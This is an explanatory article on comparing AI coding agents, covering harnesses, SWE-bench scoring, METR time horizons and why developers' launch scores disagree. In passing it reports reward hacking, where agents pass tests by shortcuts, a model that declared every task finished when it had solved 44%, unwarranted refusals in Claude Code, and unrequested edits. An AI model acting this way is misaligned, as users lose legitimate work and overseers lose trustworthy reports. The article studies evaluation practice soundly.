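# Telling frontier coding agents apart: why independent testers keep repeating their tests

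## What is being compared when one coding agent is tested against another?

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Someone types a request such as "fix this bug", and the agent works for minutes or hours before returning changed code. The program is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, manages how much text the model has in front of it, and determines when the work stops. A native harness is one that the model's developer sells with the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

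Developers and independent testers both publish scores for coding agents, and people tend to quote them under the model's name alone. That name describes only part of what was tested. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

### One bug, from report to patch

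SymPy is an open-source Python library for algebra. A user once reported that its function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report was a few lines long and contained the input and Python's error message, which showed that the code had used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the report as an example of a clear, fair test task.

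Suppose an agent receives this bug report and a copy of SymPy's code. The harness first writes a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex puts in the prompt before the bug report: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the model may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder.

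The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to act, for example by searching every file for `kernS`. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next tool call might open the file that the search found. The agent might then run the user's example to reproduce the crash, edit the function so that `kern` always has a value, and run the example again. It might also run SymPy's existing tests in case the edit broke something else. If a test fails, the harness adds the error text to the prompt and the model can try another edit. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call. That message usually reports that the work is done, but it can also be a question.

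The trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's guide distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. An agent can announce that a flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation. Likewise, the announcement that `kernS` now works is part of the trajectory, and the edited file is the outcome.

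Every result goes back into the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. A long job can involve hundreds of tool calls and fill the model's context window, which is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Bolin describes Codex's main remedy as compaction, in which the harness replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. This can lose details, including why an earlier fix failed. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* introduced an alternative for Codex in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier context. Three hours into a job, two agents with the same model may therefore be working from quite different records of the first hour.

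The user also chooses an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before and between actions. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes five levels, from `low` to `max`, which also affect how the model acts. At lower levels, Claude models make fewer tool calls and go straight to action, while at higher levels they may make more calls and explain a plan first. Anthropic warns that `low` makes Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long agent prompts. On the SymPy bug, that could determine whether the model runs the existing tests.

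Harnesses vary a great deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source harnesses. Seven rely mainly on a loop like the one above, in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result. Another, Agentless, runs a fixed sequence of stages with no feedback loop, while Moatless Tools searches a tree of candidate fixes. The number of tools the model can call ranges from zero (in Aider, where the user does the navigating) to 37.

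### How a benchmark turns the work into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. The best-known one for coding agents is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Pull requests are proposed code changes, which developers can submit in response to issues, meaning bug reports or feature requests. The researchers kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

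The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests. What it hands in is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. To grade the patch, the benchmark's software

1. restores the project to its state before the fix and installs it,
2. adds the tests from the original pull request,
3. applies the agent's patch, and
4. runs the tests and compares the results with those of the real fix.

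The agent must pass every test in two groups. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. For the SymPy bug, the new test checks that `kernS` turns `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the right expression. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the original fix, and should still pass after the agent's changes. The median task has 51 of them. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to produce any valid patch all score zero.

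The score for the whole benchmark is the pass rate, also written pass@1, which is the share of tasks the agent solves in one attempt. An agent that solves 400 of 500 tasks has a pass rate of 80%. The pass rate doesn't measure how the agent solved the tasks, how long it took, or whether a maintainer would like the code.

SWE-bench Verified, one of two benchmarks that come up constantly in comparisons, is a set of 500 Python tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released it in August 2024, after 93 software developers had screened a larger sample for vague issues and unfair tests. Testers don't always run all 500 tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI runs only the 484 it has validated on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

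Terminal-Bench gives agents whole jobs to do at a computer's command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model, and an automatic test suite checks the result. The set of tasks changes between versions. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), and the first release of 3.0 had 74, according to the Terminal-Bench team. By September 2026, OpenAI was quoting scores on version 4.0.

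### Writing code and working as an agent

Older coding tests, such as HumanEval, mostly posed self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. They measured whether a model could write correct code from an exact description. Fixing a bug in a real project also requires finding the code to change, and the average SWE-bench project has 438,000 lines of code.

The first SWE-bench experiments give a rough idea of how much finding the right code matters. In those tests, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the 2023 models wrote their patches in one attempt rather than working as agents. Claude 2, the best performer, solved 1.96% of the issues. It solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that the real fix had changed, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines around the change. Showing the model the right place therefore tripled its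 score but left about 94% of the issues unsolved, so writing the fix was still the bigger obstacle for a model of that generation.

Today's agents do the finding themselves, and much else. This wider skill, usually called agentic capability, consists of choosing the next step, using tools properly, recovering from errors, working out what the user wants, and knowing when to stop or ask. Anthropic's guide notes that it is harder to test than a single answer because a mistake early in a long job can spread into everything after it.

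Some of this is visible in trajectories. Rombaut summarises several studies that compared successful attempts with failed ones. In one, failed attempts were 12% to 82% longer, and in another, they tended to repeat the same actions without adapting to the results. A third found that locating the bug was the main bottleneck, and that agents which wrote tests early succeeded more often. These are correlations, and hard tasks probably produce both long attempts and failures. Rombaut also cautions that some of these studies ran different models in different harnesses, so a long or repetitive trajectory could be due to the model or the harness.

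Knowing when to stop is a separate skill from solving the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 trajectories from four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted its work as finished in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

An agent's understanding of what the user wants is even harder to score. In one SWE-bench issue, a user reported that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called `copy`, and asked whether they had missed something. An agent could reasonably make the setting work, or conclude that the behaviour was intended. The maintainers instead declared the setting obsolete and added a warning. A human colleague would probably have asked first. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does this in Codex when the answer could change the outcome, and meanwhile continues with work that doesn't depend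 on the reply. SWE-bench can't reward this behaviour because nobody is there to answer, and an agent that stops with a question instead of a patch gets zero, the same as one that breaks the code.

### What a result has to name

Some leaderboards already rank pairs of a model and a harness. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the top two entries were GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at 34.4%, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, at 33.8%. Both the model and the harness differ between those entries, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. Bulut (2026) points out in *Model or Scaffold?* that the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. A tester who wants to compare models can run them all in one plain harness, and SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking for that purpose. A tester who wants to know which product to buy will prefer to run each model in its native harness.

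Naming the model and the tool it runs in is still not enough, because the tool can change from week to week. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes several such changes that affected Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Tests run with default settings used high effort on March 3, but medium effort after Anthropic lowered the default on March 4. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, which affected interactive users more than automated tests. From April 16 to April 20, a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had seen no harm from it in weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

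Two testers could therefore have published different but correct scores for "Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" a few weeks apart. These changes would not have affected a third tester who used a separate harness and reached the same model through Anthropic's API (the interface other programs use to call it).

A result that someone else can interpret, or repeat, needs at least the following.

| To be named | Why the label alone is not enough |
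|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the version in the API and in Codex, according to OpenAI |
| Harness and its version | Claude Code's built-in instructions changed twice in five days in April 2026 |
| Effort setting | If the tester leaves it unset, Claude Opus 5 runs at high and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium |
| Tools and extra instructions | OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on one coding benchmark with an added message that called for clean, mergeable code |
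| Internet access | Many tasks come from public projects, where the real fix is online |
| Limits on time, steps and cost | Rombaut counts step limits and cost caps among the incidental choices that get mixed up with a harness's design in its score |
| Hosting endpoint (the server that runs the model) | Codex can connect to other companies' servers, which may assemble the prompt differently, as Bolin notes |
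| Date of the run | Defaults and bugs come and go under an unchanged product name |
| Task set and number of attempts | Epoch AI's 484 tasks and the official 500 share one name |

The same effort setting can mean different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic, for example, recalibrated the levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and advises developers to test again instead of carrying a setting over. Epoch AI warns that some harnesses also fix or adjust the effort level themselves, in ways that an evaluator can neither see nor correct.

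Published results often omit much of this list. Bulut analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified and found no disclosed model for 34 of them. Each score on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra is the highest at any effort level, so two numbers in the same column may come from different effort settings.

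## Why do reviewers test again after every release?

Nathan Lambert, who reviews new models in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a direct case for constant retesting in his essay *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026). After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, he used both for several days and then explained why he had barely looked at their launch scores.

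He begins with the period from roughly 2023 to 2025, when anyone could notice that a model with better scores was also better to use. Developers were still adding basic abilities such as tool use and extended reasoning. His examples of such models include GPT-4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By February 2026, he argues, that link had weakened. Opus 4.6 had slightly better search scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer. Neither fact convinced him that he was using a much better model. He also describes two launches from 2025 that gave the wrong impression. Claude 4 came out in May with small benchmark gains, but he later concluded that its gains in real use were large. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, the general feeling was that Google was back in the lead, but about two months later the model hardly mattered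 among coding agents.

Lambert expected agents' progress to be so fast and uneven over the next few months, and maybe years, that "consistent testing and clear articulation will be the only way to monitor it". He planned to keep publishing which models he used and why, and advised readers to keep using several.

All this is one experienced user's judgement after a few days, and Lambert says part of it comes from reading other people's reports. Readers can still compare the forecast with what happened during the rest of 2026.

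### How fast the leading models improve

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures speed with the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first do a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

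P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

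In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had warned in May that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 had been about one hour.

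At the November rate, the frontier horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months and 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year. The best agent tested a year ago therefore has roughly a tenth of the current leader's horizon.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, because some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would still mean growth of 8-fold to 13-fold a year.

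Individual horizons are much less certain. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which corresponds to over a year of progress at the current rate. METR published horizons for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on February 20, fifteen days after their release, but Lambert could hardly use measurements this uncertain to tell which of the two was better.

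A noisy result may have led Cotra to overcorrect her forecast. In January 2026, she guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, she thought that guess was much too low because of Opus 4.6. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, though the tasks had changed in the meantime.

A tenfold rise in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Models could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. Today's leading models have horizons well beyond that easier range.

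Users with messier work may see much slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Naam converted the projected horizons from another index of model ability, so they aren't METR's own measurements. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. The tenfold figure is good evidence that old test results go out of date quickly, but weak evidence about how much more of someone's actual job an agent can do this year.

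### A new model every few weeks

The timing of releases adds to the problem. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives dates for four of Anthropic's Opus releases, and Anthropic confirms the April date. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the dates below are the days METR published their time horizons, so the models came out on or before those dates.

| Date in 2026 | Some of the year's coding models |
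|---|---|
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| By April 10 | GPT-5.4 |
| By April 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22) |

Between February and September, Anthropic alone released a new Opus about every eight weeks. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The agent makes about 1,000 attempts, tasks or equipment often break and need repair, and reviewers then check for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR doesn't manage this for every model, and its list of recent models without a horizon has included Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

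A tester who waits may also lose the chance to test a model. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, it recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

A newer model isn't always better for its users. Maier reports that users called Opus 4.7 worse than its predecessor and complained that it refused too often. In April, they filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in Claude Code, more than in any earlier month on record. Satisfied users rarely file reports, so complaints are a poor measure of quality, but they give reviewers something specific to check.

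### Does progress come evenly?

Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that new models don't improve at everything by a similar amount, so a reviewer can't reliably test one on a few tasks and estimate the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found that three sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers.

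The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 also involves programming, but the model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

METR's November results show a similar split between checkable work and judgement. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find, though, that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score.

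Even within software engineering, the leading agents can rank differently from one test to the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks from autumn 2026.

The first is Real-SWE, described in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). Its ten tasks come from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some of its customers set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect nothing. The agent has to handle all three cases, respect exemptions and report each settled sale to the tax service. Specific Labs ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, the products an engineer would use.

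*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 100 new tasks written by experienced engineers, nearly all for open-source projects. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Every model ran in the same platform harness, which gave each model the type of tools its developer trains it to use.

| | Real-SWE | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
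|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Tasks | 10 | 100 |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 5 |
| Harness for these models | Native (Claude Code or Codex) | One platform harness |
| Main score | Share of attempts that solve the task | Average credit, including partial credit |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 67.3% |

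Chance alone could explain the Real-SWE order. Each agent made 80 attempts, eight at each of ten tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded 31 times and Astra 27 times, a gap of 5 percentage points. Even if every attempt were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 7.6 points. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A single task that one agent always solved and the other always failed would shift the gap by 10 points.

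Chance is much less likely to explain the ExpertCrowd-SWE order. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 17.2 points, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 22.1, and scored higher on 70 of the 100 tasks. There may therefore be no real reversal, because Fable 5.1 might have been lucky in September, or ten tasks might have been too few to represent the work.

If the reversal is real, the scoring rule probably isn't the cause. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit to an agent that meets some of a task's weighted criteria, while Real-SWE's headline score gives none. Failing a must-pass criterion on ExpertCrowd-SWE caps the score, for example at 60%, and breaking certain other rules, such as the ban on editing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. But Astra also leads on ExpertCrowd-SWE when only complete solutions count, with full credit on 23.4% of its attempts against 8.6% for Fable 5.1.

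The harness could be responsible. Claude Code may help Fable 5.1 more than Codex helps Astra, and that advantage would disappear in a shared harness. The tools in ExpertCrowd-SWE weren't identical either, since the Claude models had a separate editing tool and Astra edited files through its command line. Vrdoljak and colleagues say such differences could account for part of a gap, and they plan to repeat the tests with one shared tool.

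The tasks differ just as much. Real-SWE's agents work on company code and may have to use other services, while ExpertCrowd-SWE's agents work offline on open-source projects. Fable 5.1 could really be better at the first kind of work and worse at the second. Effort settings could also explain the different results, because ExpertCrowd-SWE ran both models at maximum effort, and they may have run at other settings in Claude Code and Codex.

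ExpertCrowd-SWE tried each task five times with Claude Opus 5 and kept the 100 that were difficult for current leading models. This might also have put Fable 5.1 at a disadvantage, if it favoured problems that are especially hard for Claude models. Opus 5.5 still came first, so a large effect of this kind seems unlikely.

Someone could separate most of these explanations by running both models in both kinds of harness on the same tasks. Neither benchmark did that.

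The top of the ExpertCrowd-SWE ranking gives clearer evidence of uneven ability, because the harness and the tasks stay the same. Opus 5.5 and Astra are 3.6 points apart, a gap that isn't statistically significant. Yet on 14 tasks their scores differ by at least 40 points, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six. In a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a library for running background work, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which finished 35 points behind Opus 5.5 overall, averaged 75.6% on the same task.

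The two leaders also differ in reliability. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full credit in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Users who can generate several solutions and check them have a reason to choose Opus 5.5, while those who get one attempt might prefer Astra.

These results support Lambert's forecast of uneven progress, but they count against the strongest version of his conclusion, that consistent testing by individual reviewers is the only way to follow progress. METR can track the overall pace without reviewing every release, and ExpertCrowd-SWE separated models that an older benchmark, DeepSWE, had placed within 0.9 points of one another. But neither can provide a ranking that holds for all kinds of coding work, or one that lasts.

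### The same product name, a different agent

A reviewer who retests only when a new model comes out will miss some changes, because developers keep updating the harness in between. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists roughly 130 versions between April 20 and September 18, 2026, or nearly one a day. Many of them probably don't affect test results, but the September 18 version easily could. It made Claude Code read AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, in any project without a CLAUDE.md file (Anthropic's own format).

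Testers can look up a change like that, but the three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026 were harder to identify. In one, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because high effort sometimes made users wait so long that the program seemed frozen. It explained the change in a message inside Claude Code. Users soon said the product felt less intelligent, but most of them left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it easier to see. The company restored the old default after more complaints.

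The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper to resume. People noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. Some also reported reaching their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes was a side effect of the bug. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard for Anthropic to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

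Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were not using the same builds as the public, and that the company's usual evaluations were too narrow to catch the small drop caused by the 25-word limit.

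Outsiders found evidence in their own records. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and published the results on GitHub. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms it describes closely match hers. Records of ordinary work are limited as evidence because the work changes from month to month, and harder or easier jobs could alter an agent's behaviour even if the product stayed the same.

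A product can change in this way without anything breaking. Maier points out that a seller can adjust the quality of a hosted model with a control that customers can't see, and that this requires no bad intent. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower effort setting was a reasonable attempt to save time, but it still left users with a less capable agent.

### When a user can ignore the new release

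Most people who use coding agents don't run their own comparison every eight weeks, and when the leading agent is only slightly better, they have good reason not to. Testing takes time, changing tools takes more, and another release may soon reverse the order.

Suppose a developer gives an agent five tasks a day and expects the next important release in eight weeks, after about 200 tasks. If a benchmark score is very roughly the chance of success on each task, Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over Astra would mean about seven more successes. If each failure wastes half an hour, switching would save less than four hours, which is less time than a day of testing would take.

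A day of testing wouldn't reliably find such a small lead. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each of the two models 500 times and still couldn't establish which was better. The Opus 5.5 runs alone would have used about 650 hours of machine time, at the median of 80 minutes per attempt. The researchers advise readers to give little weight to differences below about 5 points between neighbouring models.

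By the same calculation, a large lead such as Opus 5.5's 20.8 points over Fable 5.1 would mean about 42 extra successes in those 200 tasks and 21 hours saved. On Real-SWE, Astra succeeded in 33.8% of its attempts in Codex, compared with 16.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same product. A developer who skipped that upgrade because most leads are small would have made a serious mistake, at least on work like Real-SWE's.

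Waiting therefore makes sense when the candidates are close, the user's current agent already handles the work, and someone checks the results. It makes less sense for a company that runs thousands of tasks or lets agents work unsupervised. It is also a poor rule for jobs that agents couldn't do at all a few months ago, because a new model may do them routinely. A user who stays with one product still needs to notice when it gets worse.

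Anyone who waits also relies on someone else to measure whether the latest gap is 3 points or 20. Reviewers can justify repeated testing more easily than a single user can, because one careful comparison can inform thousands of decisions.

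## Why are the developers' own scores not enough?

The first scores for a new model usually come from its developer, in a launch-day table that also lists a few rivals. Each developer sets up its own tests and often copies its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Comparing scores from two developers' tables can therefore mislead a user about whether the gap between two models is 3 points or 20, even if both tables are accurate.

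### Four launches in one week

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collects their launch scores on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie writes that, going by these scores alone, Meta had the best model for agentic coding and Fable 5.1 was far behind.

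None of the developers tested all four models. The table in *Muse Spark 1.3* compares Meta's model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while OpenAI's table includes Fable 5.1 but no Meta model. The launch documents, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also describe different tests or give little detail about them.

| DeepSWE v1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
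| Score | 75.4% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Effort setting | Max | Whichever scored highest | Max |
| Harness | mini-swe-agent | Not named | Not named |
| Attempts per task | Not given on the launch page | Not given on the launch page | 5 |

The information about Muse Spark's harness comes from Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing From DeepSWE's* (2026), which summarises Meta's separate notes on its methods.

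Muse Spark's lead over Astra is 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 113. OpenAI reports the score from whichever effort setting did best, and that rule alone could produce a larger difference. Suppose a model is equally good at five settings, and luck shifts each measured score by about 2 points. The highest of the five scores will then be about 2.3 points too high on average. This would have helped Astra, so it can't explain Muse Spark's lead, but it shows that a 1.3-point difference is weak evidence that one model is better.

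The same rule might have helped Fable 5.1. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that also tests whether a change is clean enough to merge, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher effort, it sometimes made small edits that nobody had requested. Anthropic reports a similar problem on DeepSWE, where some of Fable 5.1's failed attempts handled an ambiguous task more thoroughly than the hidden tests allowed. Anthropic doesn't say how many, and other models may have lost points in the same way.

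Fable 5.1's deficit was probably at least partly real, since it also finished 17 points behind Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE in November, when both ran in one harness. There is less support for Muse Spark's first place. Tenten found that Datacurve's public leaderboard still didn't list the model on September 4. (The first version of Tenten's own article had mistaken Meta's comparison for a third-party leaderboard result.)

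Outsiders couldn't repeat Meta's test either, because Meta was holding back the max setting for further safety testing, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported. The testing company Artificial Analysis therefore used the next setting down, the only version customers could buy. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, Muse Spark scored 61 on the company's general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1's 66. The index covers much more than coding, so this result doesn't disprove the DeepSWE score.

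### How accurate numbers mislead

AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, gives an even clearer example from the same week.

| AutomationBench | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 49.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Muse Spark's score in Meta's table is 8 points higher than Astra's in OpenAI's. But Muse Spark scored slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra beat Opus 5 by 14.5 points in OpenAI's. The two older models' scores suggest that Astra is better and that Meta's version of the test was much easier. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but the tables don't show which.

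Developers sometimes report scores from different versions of a benchmark. Meta reports a score of 86.7% for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic reports 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Developers can also run the same benchmark in different harnesses. In October, Google tested Gemini 4 Argon on DeepSWE in mini-swe-agent, while Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, according to the website LLM Reference.

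A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how they are counted. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of tool use. The model succeeded in 77.8% of attempts, solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once and solved 73.1% every time. Anthropic could truthfully report any of these as the model's score. Developers often follow each benchmark's own convention, so the counting method can vary within one document. In its notes on an earlier Muse Spark, Meta used a single attempt on SWE-bench but counted the best of five on ZeroBench, a test with images.

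Developers may also leave out tasks or change the test conditions. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because, in each, the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. It also removed the six-hour time limit. Both decisions are reasonable, but they mean Fable 5.1's score of 87.6% isn't comparable with a score on all 200 tasks under the usual limit.

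Fable 5.1's scores may also include work by an older Claude model, which can take over when Fable's safety filters block a request. In a ProgramBench experiment comparing single agents with teams, this fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but under 1% of all turns. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic instead gave Fable 5.1 zero on tasks where the filters intervened.

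Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. It scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards may therefore lower the score by several points, although chance could account for part of the gap.

Extra instructions can matter as much as the model. On FrontierCode, OpenAI added a request for clean, mergeable code, and Astra scored 64.5% to Fable 5.1's 63.6%. Anthropic had found that an instruction to be brief reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested edits, but the score it published came from a run without such an instruction. OpenAI says its message resembles part of Codex's standard instructions and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Astra's score may therefore be a fair estimate for Codex users, but the 0.9-point lead isn't evidence that Astra is the better model.

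Marie objects that a developer may run a fresh test of its new model with the newest harness and the highest effort setting, but use older or less favourable results for its rivals. He sees nothing wrong with quoting a rival's published score if the source is clear and the test is the same.

### When someone else runs the test

Databricks makes OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about historical US Treasury documents. Databricks measured a score of 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic measured 67.1% for Mythos 5, the version of that model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to the form of the documents, because it gave the model extracted text while Databricks had the model read page images.

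The disagreement over OSWorld 2.0 was smaller. Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5, but the benchmark's creators got 70.2% when they ran the model. OpenAI quotes the lower figure and notes that it comes from the official settings, while Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. Anthropic says these changes were fixes and that it reported them to the creators. The creators' figure also covers only tasks that work without internet access, so the changes may not explain the whole gap.

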